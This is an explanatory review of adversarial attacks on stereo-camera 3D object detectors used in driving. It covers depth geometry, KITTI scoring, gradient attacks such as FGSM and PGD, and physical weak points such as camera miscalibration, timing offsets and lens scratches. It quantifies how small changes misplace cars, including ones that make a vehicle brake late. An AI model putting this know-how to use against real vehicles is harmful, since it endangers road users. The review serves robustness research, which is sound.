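# Adversarial attacks on stereo-based 3D object detection, and why defences are few

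## How two images become 3D boxes, and what an adversarial attack is

A stereo 3D object detector is a computer vision model that takes two images of a scene, from cameras mounted side by side, and outputs labelled 3D boxes around the objects in it. Its main use is in driving, where a vehicle has to locate nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians before it can plan a path between them. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate change to its input that makes the output wrong. The change can be too faint for a person to notice, and it can make the detector misplace a box, miss a car, or draw a box around empty road.

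Each box is a cuboid, which *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes with eight values: the three coordinates of its centre, its length, width, height, heading angle and class. Distance from the camera is the hard part to estimate, which is why stereo systems use a second camera. A LiDAR scanner measures distance directly with laser pulses, but *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts its price at $10,000 to $100,000, compared with $100 to $1,000 for a camera. A single camera gives only indirect cues to distance, such as how large a car looks. *StereoDETR* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that single-camera detectors are about half as accurate as stereo ones.

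### From disparity to depth

The closer an object is, the more its horizontal position differs between the two images. This difference, in pixels, is the disparity. Software first rectifies the image pair, warping both images so that any point in the scene lies on the same row in each, and then searches for the matching point along that row.

Suppose a point lies at depth Z and at sideways offset X from the left camera. With a focal length f, measured in pixels, it lands at fX/Z in the left image. The right camera sits a distance B to the side (the baseline), so there the point lands at f(X − B)/Z. Subtracting one position from the other gives a disparity d of fB/Z, or, in the form that Chen, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *StereoVGGT*, call the standard binocular imaging model:

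Z = fB / d

The cameras that recorded KITTI, the dataset of German road scenes that most of this research uses, have a focal length of about 720 pixels and a baseline of about 0.54 metres, so fB is about 389. A car 10 metres away has a disparity of 39 pixels, and a car 40 metres away has 9.7. Between 39 and 40 metres the disparity changes by less than a quarter of a pixel, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) also point out in *DSGN*.

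Differentiating the formula shows that a small disparity error produces a depth error of roughly Z²/(fB) times its size. An error of one pixel changes the depth estimate by 26 centimetres at 10 metres and by about 4 metres at 40 metres. In *Stereo R-CNN based 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Chen and Shen (2019) found that their detector's disparity error stayed under half a pixel while its depth error grew with distance. An attacker who can shift matches by a single pixel can therefore change the estimated depth of a far car much more than that of a near one.

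### How a network matches the two images

Stereo matching takes each point in one image and finds the point in the other that shows the same part of the scene. Most neural networks that do this follow four steps.

The network first extracts features by running convolutional layers with the same weights over both images. This turns each small patch into a vector of numbers that describes it. These vectors are easier to tell apart than raw colours, since the same shade of grey recurs along a row of road surface. The resulting feature maps are coarser than the images, often a quarter of the width and height or less.

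Next comes the cost volume, a table that scores every candidate disparity for every pixel. StereoDETR, the detector that Mu and colleagues built, fills its quarter-resolution table by correlation:

CV(i, j, d) = (1/64) · Σ_c f_left(i, j, c) · f_right(i − d, j, c)

Here i is the column, j is the row, and c runs over the 64 numbers in each feature vector. The network shifts the right feature map sideways by d columns, multiplies it with the left one entry by entry, and averages the products over c. Although the result is called a "cost", a high value means the two vectors are similar. Other networks join the two vectors into one, and later layers compare them.

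The raw scores are poor where the scene is blank or repetitive, and meaningless where only one camera has a clear view. Cost aggregation corrects some of these errors by passing the volume through more convolutional layers, so that scores at neighbouring pixels and disparities influence one another. PSMNet, a widely used matching network, stacks three hourglass-shaped modules for this purpose. Aggregation fills in the disparities across a blank car door from the door's edges, but it also makes the disparity at one pixel depend on image content some distance away, so changing one part of an image can alter the disparity estimated in another.

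The last step is the disparity output. Taking the best-scoring candidate outright would block gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, because a hard choice has no useful derivative. Most networks use a soft arg-min instead: they convert the costs into probabilities and take the average,

d̂ = Σ_d d × softmax(−c_d)

where c_d is the cost of candidate d. If the probabilities split evenly between 10 and 30 pixels, the output is 20, a disparity that neither candidate supports. The smoothness that makes training possible also gives an attacker a derivative of the output with respect to every input pixel.

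The usual score for this stage is the D1 error, the percentage of pixels with the wrong disparity. KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015*, which has 200 training and 200 test scenes, counts a pixel as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%. The lowest D1 error in its table is 1.37%, but the threshold allows large depth errors for distant objects. If a car is 40 metres away and its true disparity is 9.7 pixels, a network that outputs 6.8 pixels places it at 57 metres, and the pixel still counts as correct.

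### KITTI and the scores for boxes

KITTI has a separate benchmark for box detection, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, with 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images containing 80,256 labelled objects in all. Researchers do not have the test labels, so they submit predictions to a server. Those who need the true boxes usually split the training images into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. The dataset is small by current standards. Mao and colleagues list it as 1.5 hours of driving, all by day and in good weather.

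The standard score is average precision. A detector gives each box a confidence, and a user keeps only the boxes above a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of kept boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it is high when lowering the threshold adds most of the real objects before it adds many false boxes.

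In KITTI, a predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 70% for cars, or 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. Intersection over union is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. According to KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation*, the 3D benchmark compares the full cuboids, which gives the score AP3D, while the bird's-eye-view benchmark compares only their outlines from above, so errors in height don't affect the score.

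The 70 percent overlap threshold requires accurate depth. If a car is 4 metres long and points away from the camera, a predicted box that is otherwise perfect falls below the threshold once it is about 0.7 metres too near or too far. A disparity error of 2.7 pixels causes this at 10 metres, but a sixth of a pixel is enough at 40 metres. An experiment by Mu and colleagues shows how much the score depends on depth. Their single-image branch reached an AP3D of 16.91 on KITTI's validation cars with its own depth estimates, and 56.76 when they substituted the true depths and changed nothing else.

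KITTI reports results at three difficulty levels and ranks methods by their "moderate" results. "Easy" objects are fully visible and at least 40 pixels tall. "Moderate" objects are at least 25 pixels tall and may be partly hidden. "Hard" objects have the same minimum height but may be difficult to see. With KITTI's focal length, a car 1.5 metres tall appears 25 pixels tall at about 43 metres, so the benchmark measures little about how well methods detect cars farther away.

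Mao and colleagues note that average precision penalises a missed car about equally whether it is close to the vehicle or far off, though missing the close one is much more dangerous. Scores from different years may also not be comparable, because in October 2019 KITTI switched from averaging precision at 11 recall levels to 40. Li, Chen and Shen reported 34.05 for their detector on the moderate test cars, and later tables list it at 30.23.

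### Three detector designs

Stereo R-CNN, DSGN and pseudo-LiDAR use depth at different points in the pipeline, and this affects what an attacker has to disturb.

Li and colleagues built Stereo R-CNN from Faster R-CNN, a single-image detector that first proposes regions likely to hold an object and then examines each one more closely. Stereo R-CNN proposes regions using the left and right feature maps joined together. It is trained to propose the union of an object's left and right boxes, so a good proposal covers the object in both views. The network then derives a left box and a right box from each proposal, which guarantees that the two belong to the same object. Because rectification puts the object on the same rows in both images, the boxes share their vertical position and height and differ only in horizontal position and width.

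For each pair of boxes, a second stage predicts the object's class, its real dimensions and the angle from which the camera views it. It also finds a keypoint in the left image, the bottom corner of the 3D box that falls between the left and right edges of the 2D box. The four edges of the left box, the two sides of the right box and the keypoint give seven equations for four unknowns: the three coordinates of the object's centre and its heading. The Gauss-Newton method, a standard least-squares solver, then produces a first 3D box.

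This first box fits the images well but is often at the wrong distance, since its depth comes from the edges of two rough rectangles. The method therefore uses the raw pixels to correct the depth. It treats the object as a cuboid, which fixes how much nearer or farther each pixel is than the centre. For each trial depth of the centre, it calculates where each pixel in the left image should appear in the right image and adds up the squared colour differences. It tries 50 depths half a metre apart, then 20 depths five centimetres apart around the best of them, and refits the box using the depth with the smallest total.

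Most of the detector's accuracy comes from that search. On cars of moderate difficulty in the validation set, AP3D was 7.75 without it, 32.00 with it, and 36.69 once the whole box had been refitted. The search relies entirely on photometric consistency, the condition that a point in the scene looks the same in both images. Li and colleagues argue that their alignment tolerates changes of brightness because every pixel in the region contributes. That is reasonable for ordinary lighting, but the argument doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the pixel values. Chen and colleagues, who built DSGN, suspected that comparing raw colours would also work less well when part of the object is hidden.

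DSGN starts like a matching network, using the same feature extractor on both images, but its cost volume holds equally spaced candidate depths instead of candidate disparities. It uses depths because, under the formula Z = fB/d, whole-pixel steps in disparity correspond to depths centimetres apart close to the camera and metres apart far away. For each candidate depth, DSGN pairs the left features with the right features shifted by the corresponding disparity, then processes the result with 3D convolutions. It has no separate depth search at the end.

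The volume then has two uses. One branch reduces it to a depth map with a soft arg-min, and LiDAR measurements supervise that branch during training. The other branch warps the volume from camera coordinates into a regular grid of the space in front of the car. A pixel (u, v) at depth Z goes to

x = (u − c_u) · Z / f, y = (v − c_v) · Z / f

where (c_u, c_v) is the image centre. Each cell of the grid now carries evidence about whether a surface is there. Further layers compress the grid into a map from above, and the detector predicts boxes on that map by adjusting templates of typical size. A single training loss covers depth and boxes together.

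The detection branch takes the volume as input, with its full spread of probabilities over depth, and does not use the finished depth map. A DSGN depth map that looks right therefore doesn't guarantee correct boxes.

Pseudo-LiDAR takes the opposite approach and separates depth estimation from detection. A stereo network estimates a depth map, the two equations above turn every pixel into a point in space, and a detector designed for real LiDAR scans processes the resulting point cloud. This is appealing because any good depth network works with almost any good LiDAR detector. In *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection*, Qian, Garg and colleagues (2020) credit the idea with drastically narrowing the accuracy gap between stereo cameras and LiDAR.

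The depth map is also a bottleneck, because it is the detector's only input. At a car's outline, the soft arg-min can average the car's depth with the background's, leaving streaks of points behind the car. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (2019) identifies faraway objects as the method's main weakness, as expected when depth error grows with the square of distance, and changes the stereo network and its training loss to favour accurate distant depth. In early versions, the conversion to points also blocked gradients between the detector and the images, so the two networks had to be trained separately. Qian and colleagues made the conversion differentiable, which improved accuracy and let gradients from the final boxes reach the pixels.

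### The detectors of 2025 and 2026

Newer models are faster than these designs on KITTI, and more accurate than Stereo R-CNN. The leading recent ones are StereoDETR and its successor DDStereo, which Mu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe as a detector for both known and unknown obstacles. The table gives results for cars on the KITTI test server, taken from the StereoDETR and DDStereo papers. The times come from different hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

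| Detector | Extra training data | Moderate AP3D | Time per image pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo R-CNN (2019) | none | 30.23 | 200 ms |
| DSGN (2020) | LiDAR | 52.18 | 670 ms |
| StereoDistill (2023) | LiDAR | 66.39 | 400 ms |
| DSC3D (2025) | none | 42.54 | 110 ms |
| StereoDETR (2025) | none | 41.17 | 17.6 ms |
| DDStereo (2026) | none | 43.97 | 24 ms |

The DDStereo paper describes its moderate-difficulty score as better than all existing stereo approaches. This holds only for detectors trained without LiDAR, because the paper's own comparison includes ESGN, which scores 46.39 and which the StereoDETR paper lists as LiDAR-trained. Older detectors trained with LiDAR are still much more accurate, but they are far too slow for a moving car.

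StereoDETR and DDStereo share a simpler structure than DSGN's. Both predict each object's class, size, heading and image position from the left image alone. They estimate a coarse depth map from a correlation volume built from both images, then read one depth value per object at a single sampled point, so a wrong value there moves the entire box.

### Perturbations, gradients and adversarial training

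Most work on the robustness of 3D detectors concerns problems such as fog and sensor noise. The survey by Song and colleagues, for instance, relies on KITTI-C, a version of KITTI from a project that defined 27 kinds of corruption. The KITTI-C score is an average over kinds and severities of corruption. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a change chosen to make the model err, so the relevant figure is the worst case within some set of allowed changes, not the average.

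The usual set caps the change to each pixel value at a perturbation budget, ε. A budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, is hard to notice in a photograph. Write x for the input (here the image pair), y for the correct answer, θ for the model's parameters and L for a loss that grows as the output gets worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, in 2014:

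x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and changes every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Each change is tiny, but StereoDETR's two input images hold about 2.2 million values, and small effects in the same direction add up.

FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting image, and over a distance of ε the gradient can change. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each:

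xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. PGD needs one forward and one backward pass per step and generally finds much more damaging perturbations than FGSM, so withstanding FGSM alone is weak evidence that a defence works. To steer the model towards a particular wrong answer, such as a chosen false depth, the attacker replaces y with that answer and updates the image to decrease the loss.

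Both formulas require the model's parameters, so they are white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters. One common method is transfer, in which the attacker builds the perturbation on a different model and hopes it also works on the target. A physical attack changes the scene or the light reaching the cameras, rather than the image file.

Adversarial training is the best-known defence. In 2017 Madry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

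min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation δ within budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding parameters that keep that loss low on average over the training data (the E). Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and updates the parameters using the perturbed images. With ten steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation. The model also tends to lose some accuracy on unaltered images, and the protection may not extend to changes outside the set it trained on, such as a printed patch that exceeds the pixel budget.

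For a classifier, the loss L is just the error in the label, but a detector's loss is a sum of several terms. DSGN's has four, for depth, class, box position and how well a prediction is centred on its object. The perturbation that does most harm to one term may do little harm to another, so anyone training such a detector adversarially has to decide which loss the simulated attacker should maximise. Few people have tried, and defences for stereo 3D object detectors remain scarce. The first was published in 2020 by a team that reported finding no earlier one.

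## What a second camera adds to the ways a detector can fail

A stereo detector can misinterpret an image, just as a single-camera detector can, but it can also match the wrong points between two good images. Other failures come from the camera pair itself, such as when one camera has shifted in its mount, takes its picture slightly late, or has mud on its lens. Nearly all of these faults affect the 3D box through an error in disparity.

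### What a pixel of disparity costs

Suppose a point has a true disparity of d and the network outputs d + δd. The detector then calculates a depth of fB/(d + δd), when the right answer is Z = fB/d. The difference is

δZ = −Z · δd / (d + δd)

A small disparity error δd changes an object's estimated depth by about Z² · |δd| / (fB), where Z is the object's depth, f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. *Hierarchical Deep Stereo Matching on High-resolution Images* (Yang, Manela and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to explain why stereo is unreliable at long range. With KITTI's cameras, an error of one pixel changes the estimated depth of an object 30 metres away by about 2.3 metres.

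Under the exact formula, underestimating disparity causes a larger depth error than overestimating it by the same amount. A point 30 metres away has a disparity of 13 pixels. If the network overestimates the disparity by 3 pixels, it places the point 5.6 metres too near, but if it underestimates it by 3, it places the point 9 metres too far. An attacker who wants a vehicle to brake late therefore gets more displacement per pixel of disparity error than one who wants it to brake for no reason.

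The overlap test allows much less than this. Take a car of length L that faces along the line of sight, and shift its box by s in depth while keeping everything else correct. The true box and the shifted box share a length of L − s and together cover L + s, so a 70% overlap requires

(L − s) / (L + s) ≥ 0.7, or s ≤ 0.176 L

KITTI counts a car as detected only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%. If the car is 3.9 metres long and points along the line of sight, an otherwise correct box can be off by at most 0.69 metres in depth, which is 0.3 pixels of disparity at 30 metres. For a car crossing the road, the limit depends on its width. If it is 1.6 metres wide, the limit is 0.28 metres, or 0.12 pixels. A pedestrian box 0.8 metres deep can be off by only 0.27 metres, even though KITTI's threshold for pedestrians is 50%.

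The table applies both formulas to the 3.9-metre car. The last column gives the depth error when the network underestimates disparity by 3 pixels, the largest disparity error the D1 test allows at these distances.

| Distance | True disparity | Depth error per pixel | Disparity error that fails the 70% test | Depth error that still passes D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 38.9 px | 0.26 m | 2.7 px | 0.8 m |
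| 20 m | 19.5 px | 1.0 m | 0.67 px | 3.6 m |
| 30 m | 13.0 px | 2.3 m | 0.30 px | 9.0 m |
| 40 m | 9.7 px | 4.1 m | 0.17 px | 18 m |
| 60 m | 6.5 px | 9.2 m | 0.07 px | 52 m |

Depth errors at 60 metres matter in ordinary driving. Yang and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 40 miles per hour needs about that distance to stop. They propose using higher-resolution images, which increase f, the focal length in pixels. In their simulated dataset f is 3,578 pixels, so one pixel of disparity error at 60 metres produces a depth error of 1.9 metres instead of 9.2. Higher resolution helps against an attack only if the pixel error the attack causes doesn't grow along with the resolution.

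### What a matching score can say about boxes

Every pixel on a car more than about 9 metres away can pass the D1 test while the car's box fails the overlap test. The D1 error is also an average over the whole image. A car seen from behind at 30 metres covers about 38 by 36 pixels, or 0.3% of a KITTI image. If a network got all of those pixels wrong, its D1 error would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points.

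Even without an attack, stereo matching errors use up much of the depth error a detector can tolerate. According to *Pseudo-LiDAR++*, PSMNet's median depth error is 0.36 metres for points 20 to 30 metres away and 0.83 metres at 30 to 40 metres. Errors on one object tend to go in the same direction, so the whole car is placed too near or too far. Consistent with this, a pseudo-LiDAR detector's AP3D for cars of moderate difficulty was 73.7 when a 50% overlap was enough, but 44.9 when 70% was required. At the 70% threshold, it scored 54.0 for cars within 30 metres and 6.9 for cars between 30 and 50 metres, where the same detector scored 51.5 with real LiDAR.

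An attacker therefore needs to add very little error to make a distant car count as missed. A drop in AP3D is also ambiguous, because a car detected 0.7 metres from its true position and a car missing from the output both lower the score, although the second is far more dangerous.

A detector can predict a good box even when its depth estimates are poor. In the appendix to their DSGN paper, Chen and colleagues compared the accuracy of each predicted box with the share of accurate depth pixels inside the object. The correlation peaked at 0.45 when pixels within 0.3 metres of the true depth counted as accurate, and fell to 0.25 when the threshold was 2 metres. Quite a few boxes were good despite sizeable depth errors. Chen and colleagues think the detection layers learn to compensate for these errors.

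If an attack pushes the D1 error close to 100%, most of the depth map is off by far more than it takes to misplace a distant box. That should ruin a pseudo-LiDAR detector, whose second stage has no other input, but the effect on DSGN is unclear. A low D1 error under attack is weak evidence of safety for any of these detectors, because the attack may have shifted the disparity of one important car by half a pixel.

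### Why geometry should protect stereo, and where it stops

There are good reasons to expect stereo to be hard to attack. A single image fits infinitely many scenes, because a small car nearby and a large car far away can look identical. A single-camera network relies on patterns in its training data to choose between them, and an attacker can exploit those patterns. As Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) point out in *Stereopagnosia*, two images can determine a point's depth by geometry alone if the surface is smooth, textured and visible to both cameras, the lighting is constant, and the finish looks equally bright from every angle. Each point then has one correct match in the other image, which can be found without training.

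This protection is easy to quantify for a matcher with no learned parts that compares a patch in the left image with candidate patches in the right by the average absolute difference between pixel values. If an attacker can change every value in both images by up to ε, the attack can raise the true match's difference by at most 2ε and lower a rival's by at most 2ε. The true match still wins if its difference was originally lower than every rival's by more than 4ε. For an ε of 0.02 on a 0 to 1 scale, the required margin is 0.08, or about 20 grey levels out of 255. Patches with lettering or sharp edges often exceed that margin, but patches of asphalt usually don't.

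The argument does not hold on blank surfaces, because every candidate disparity fits about equally well. A network fills in these areas from their surroundings and its training, so it estimates depth there in much the same way as a single-camera model. On repeated texture, such as railings or brickwork, several candidates match well, and choosing the wrong one puts the disparity off by a whole repeat of the pattern. Some printed patches exploit this weakness. *A Comparative Evaluation of SGM Variants* (2019), which tested hand-designed matchers, found that slightly misaligned cameras can add to the ambiguity in these regions. Methods that match a coarse image first and then refine the result were more tolerant of misalignment.

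Occlusion removes the correct match. If a car is 10 metres away and the wall behind it is 30 metres away, their disparities differ by 26 pixels, so a 26-pixel-wide strip of wall beside the car is visible to only one camera. The strip runs along the car's outline, where errors distort the car's shape most.

Reflections break the requirement that a surface look the same from both cameras. A highlight on a car door shifts with the viewpoint. A window can reflect a building, and the disparity then gives the depth of the building's mirror image, so a matcher can pair the points correctly and still get the depth of the glass wrong. Cars have many specular (mirror-like) and transparent surfaces, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptStereo*, call the leading cause of failure in modern stereo matching.

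Learned components are a more serious problem for the argument because they can override good evidence. Wong and colleagues found small perturbations that changed the disparities that trained networks predicted, even in textured regions. The images still contained the evidence for the right match, so the weakness in those regions lay in how the networks had learned to use it.

Recent networks rely even more on learned knowledge of single images. *PromptStereo* runs Depth Anything V2, a large single-image depth model, on the left image and combines its depth map with a first disparity estimate from both images:

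d_fused = c × d_stereo + (1 − c) × d_single

The network calculates a confidence c, between 0 and 1, for each pixel. Where c is low, the starting value comes mostly from one image, and later steps refine it. This makes the network more accurate in unfamiliar scenes, and it may also resist some attacks on matching, since the single-image estimate doesn't depend on a match. But an attacker who can lower c makes the network rely more on single-image evidence, which stereo was supposed to replace. It isn't known which effect is larger.

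### A camera out of position

Rectification depends on knowing the two cameras' relative position and orientation precisely. Yang and colleagues note that temperature changes and vibration make good calibration hard to achieve, and the damage from a calibration error depends heavily on its direction.

If one camera tilts up or down, or rolls about its own axis, matching points no longer lie on the same row and the network searches in the wrong place. *Robust Uncalibrated Stereo Rectification with Constrained Geometric Distortions (USR-CGD)* (2016) says that searching along one row requires a vertical error below half a pixel. *Stereo Matching by Training a Convolutional Neural Network to Compare Image Patches* (2015) reports that standard calibration procedures leave vertical errors of up to nine pixels on Middlebury, a dataset of indoor scenes, which is equivalent to roughly 2.5 pixels on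 KITTI's much smaller images.

Networks can learn to tolerate some miscalibration. Yang and colleagues trained their network, HSM, on images with artificial vertical shifts and rotations. On 12 Middlebury scenes, imperfect calibration raised its average error from 3.9 to 4.1 pixels, while the error of ELAS, an older hand-designed matcher, rose from 8.3 to 10.8. Rolling one image by 0.05 degrees increased HSM's error by about 5%, but rolling it by 0.4 degrees doubled the error.

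Those tests left out the most deceptive case, in which one camera turns slightly towards or away from the other. Turning it by an angle θ (in radians) slides the whole image sideways by about fθ pixels. The rows still line up almost perfectly, so checking them won't reveal the turn, but every disparity is wrong by about the same amount. With KITTI's focal length, a turn of 0.1 degrees changes all disparities by 1.3 pixels and the estimated distance of a car 30 metres away by about 2.9 metres. A turn of 0.024 degrees is enough to fail the overlap test. *Beyond Row Alignment* (2026), on correcting calibration while the cameras are in use, has a mostly vertical main error measure with the same limit, so it also reports errors in the recovered rotation and direction between the cameras.

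A wrong value for the baseline scales all depths by the same percentage, so a 1% error changes a depth of 30 metres by 30 centimetres. *MAGIC* (2025), which trains a matching network on camera pairs with different baselines, found that errors of up to 2% in the assumed ratio of those baselines barely affected accuracy. That tolerance applies to training, where the images can correct the network, whereas on the road the software multiplies by the stored baseline and nothing corrects the result.

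One possible safeguard is a separate check for drift. *CalQNet* (2021) trains a small network to judge, from a single pair of images, whether one specific camera pair needs recalibrating. It was proposed because the classic check, which measures how far matched points lie from their geometrically predicted positions, depends on matching and works badly when the cameras are far out of line.

No published study appears to have measured how a stereo 3D detector's AP3D falls as calibration gets worse. The closest evidence comes from *FlowCalib* (2026), which tested detectors that combine LiDAR with cameras. Their accuracy dropped mainly when the LiDAR was misaligned and barely changed when the camera was. A stereo detector has no LiDAR, so it is probably less resilient to camera misalignment. These tests also concern accidental errors. Someone with brief access to a parked vehicle could plausibly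 turn a camera by a fraction of a degree, but no experiment seems to have tried this on a stereo detector.

### Cameras that fire at different times

If the right camera fires slightly later than the left, anything that moves in between gets a false disparity. An object moving sideways at speed u travels u·δt during a delay of δt, which has the same effect on disparity as changing the baseline by that distance. The resulting depth error is approximately

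|δZ| ≈ Z · u · δt / B

The focal length cancels out, so a sharper camera doesn't help. If the delay is 10 milliseconds, a pedestrian crossing the road 30 metres away at 1.4 metres per second appears 0.8 metres out of place. Turning affects the whole scene. A vehicle turning at 10 degrees per second rotates by 0.1 degrees in those 10 milliseconds, which produces the same 1.3-pixel error as the misaligned camera above. *MorphEyes* (2020), about a drone that can vary the distance between its cameras, calculates how fast the drone can fly with a given delay before the false disparity reaches one pixel.

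Yu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, found that depth error in their company's commercial vehicles could exceed 5 metres when the two cameras were 30 milliseconds apart. The company, PerceptIn, runs small shuttles and two-seaters limited to 20 miles per hour. Delays of that size arise easily if software pairs images by arrival time, because image processing alone varied by about 10 milliseconds and the variation could reach 100 milliseconds higher up the software stack. PerceptIn solves this with a hardware timer that triggers all cameras together. The vehicles estimate depth with a method based on ELAS, not a neural network (Yu, Tang and Liu, 2020, *On Designing Computing Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*), so this failure comes from the geometry rather than from anything a network learned.

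Stereo is much more sensitive to timing than a camera paired with LiDAR. *The Matter of Time* (2021) calculates how large a delay between camera and LiDAR is possible before the boxes for a 4.09-metre car overlap by less than 50%. At 10 metres per second, the limit is 136 milliseconds, which gives a displacement of 1.36 metres. In a stereo pair, the formula above multiplies sideways movement by Z/B, or about 56 for an object 30 metres away. At 10 metres per second sideways, a delay of 2.5 milliseconds between the two cameras is therefore enough to produce a depth error of 1.36 metres.

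This problem doesn't show up in standard benchmarks. Yu and colleagues note that KITTI's creators synchronised its sensors for researchers. *MAGIC* lists imperfect synchronisation and exposure differences among the effects that simulated training images don't reproduce. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) mentions attacks that deliberately disrupt the synchronisation between a vehicle's sensor streams, but no timing attack seems to have targeted the two cameras of a stereo 3D detector.

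### One camera blocked or altered

Rain, snow or a shadow can affect one camera and leave the other clear. To imitate this, Yang and colleagues placed a grey rectangle at the centre of one image. HSM's average error rose by only 0.1% when the rectangle covered 5,625 pixels, then climbed faster as the rectangle grew. Differences in exposure raised HSM's error from 4.0 to 4.3 pixels and ELAS's from 9.5 to 13.7. Changes of lighting, which shade the same surface differently in the two images, raised the errors much more, to 9.3 pixels for HSM and 23.6 for ELAS.

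HSM copes with a missing patch partly because Yang and colleagues trained it with random rectangles blanked out in one view, so it had to infer the hidden disparities from shape and context. This helps in the rain, but it also trains the network to produce confident depth where there is no match, which undermines the geometric argument. A defence that makes a network tolerate accidental image damage could therefore make it easier to deceive, although no one seems to have tested for this trade-off.

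If one camera fails completely, the detector can at best fall back on estimating depth from a single image, which is much less accurate. Even this requires the vehicle to detect the failure. Otherwise, the network keeps matching a good image against a useless one.

Malicious damage to a lens can be much subtler than a blocked view. He, Zhuang and colleagues (*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, 2026) designed small scratches that look like ordinary wear but produce a streak across the image when a bright light, such as a headlamp, shines through them. In tests on single-camera depth models, the streak made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away, and the effect carried over to single-camera 3D detection. They did not test stereo. With one scratched lens, the streak would have no true counterpart in the other image, so a matcher might ignore it or pair it with something else. To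 make a car at 30 metres appear to be at 41, the attack would have to reduce its disparity by about 3.5 pixels.

Direct evidence that altering one image can be enough comes only from digital attacks on stereo matching. In a supplementary test on KITTI images, Wong and colleagues perturbed only the left or only the right image. PSMNet's D1 error was about 3% on clean images. Applying FGSM to the left image alone, with a budget of 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale, raised it to 96.98%, close to the 97.33% from attacking both. Two other networks, DeepPruner and AANet, withstood this single-step attack much better. Attacks with many small steps raised the error of both PSMNet and DeepPruner above 90%, while AANet remained the most robust. With smaller budgets, changing one image was clearly less effective than changing both.

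An attacker may need access to only one camera's feed, but which camera it is may matter for a complete detector. In StereoDETR and DDStereo, the right image affects only depth, so altering it should change only where an object appears to be, whereas altering the left image could also make the object disappear. Wong and colleagues measured disparity, not boxes, and no published test seems to have compared attacks on the two cameras for either detector.

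## Pixel changes that break stereo matching

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers published four digital attacks on stereo matching networks. In the first, the attacker can make any small change to either image. The second allows only changes that look the same to both cameras, the third uses one fixed pattern for every scene, and the fourth has a version that needs no access to a stereo network. For all four attacks, the researchers measured errors in disparity, not in 3D boxes.

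### Separate changes to each image

The attack Wong and colleagues introduced in 2020 applies FGSM to both images of a stereo pair and gives each its own perturbation. The two perturbations don't have to match, so a point on a car door can become slightly brighter in one image and slightly darker in the other.

Wong and colleagues tested three networks on 40 image pairs from KITTI's 2015 stereo dataset, which they shrank to about 256 by 640 pixels to save computation. The networks fill the cost volume differently. PSMNet stacks the left and right feature vectors, and later layers learn to compare them. DeepPruner has a similar structure but compares patches of features directly. AANet correlates the two feature maps, as StereoDETR does. The table gives their D1 errors, with budgets on the 0 to 1 scale.

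| Network | Unaltered images | One step, ε = 0.002 | One step, ε = 0.02 | 40 steps, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.33% | 4.18% | 42.09% | about 87% |
| DeepPruner | 1.15% | 5.93% | 59.86% | 100% |
| PSMNet | 3.27% | 38.11% | 97.33% | 100% |

Random noise of the same size barely affected any of the networks, so the damage comes from the pattern of the changes. Even changes limited to 0.002, the smallest limit tested, raised PSMNet's error from 3% to 38%. That limit is about half a grey level on the 0 to 255 scale, finer than an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

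An attack that took 40 small steps caused more error than the one-step attack while changing the images less. On PSMNet, it reached 100% error with less than half the total pixel change. Results were similar on KITTI's older 2012 stereo images, where the 40-step attack raised error to 100% on PSMNet and DeepPruner and to 86% on AANet.

With the smallest budget, the attack mostly affected sky, foliage and evenly coloured surfaces, where the images contain little evidence about depth. With the largest budget and 40 steps, it also affected textured surfaces. The outlines of cars and people often remained recognisable in the disparity map even when their disparities were wrong. A detector might therefore still find a car but put it at the wrong distance, although Wong and colleagues did not test one. They also found that white areas needed much less perturbation than dark ones. They suspect that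 white pixels already produce strong responses inside the network, so a small addition can change the result.

Wong and colleagues attribute the ranking of the three networks to explicit matching. DeepPruner and AANet match pixels by the similarity of their features, so the correct match starts with a good score that the perturbation has to overcome. PSMNet has no built-in measure of similarity, only learned filters. The comparison between PSMNet and DeepPruner is the most informative because the two are otherwise so similar. The difference between them is large under the one-step attack but disappears after 40 steps, when both networks get every pixel wrong. Explicit matching seems to make an attack harder without preventing it.

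### How well the changes carry over to another network

Wong and colleagues also tested transfer by giving each network the perturbations they built on the other two. The table shows D1 errors for the 40-step attack with a budget of 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Network used to build the perturbation | Error on PSMNet | Error on DeepPruner | Error on AANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 100% | 13.74% | 8.46% |
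| DeepPruner | 31.20% | 100% | 5.81% |
| AANet | 48.08% | 22.25% | about 87% |

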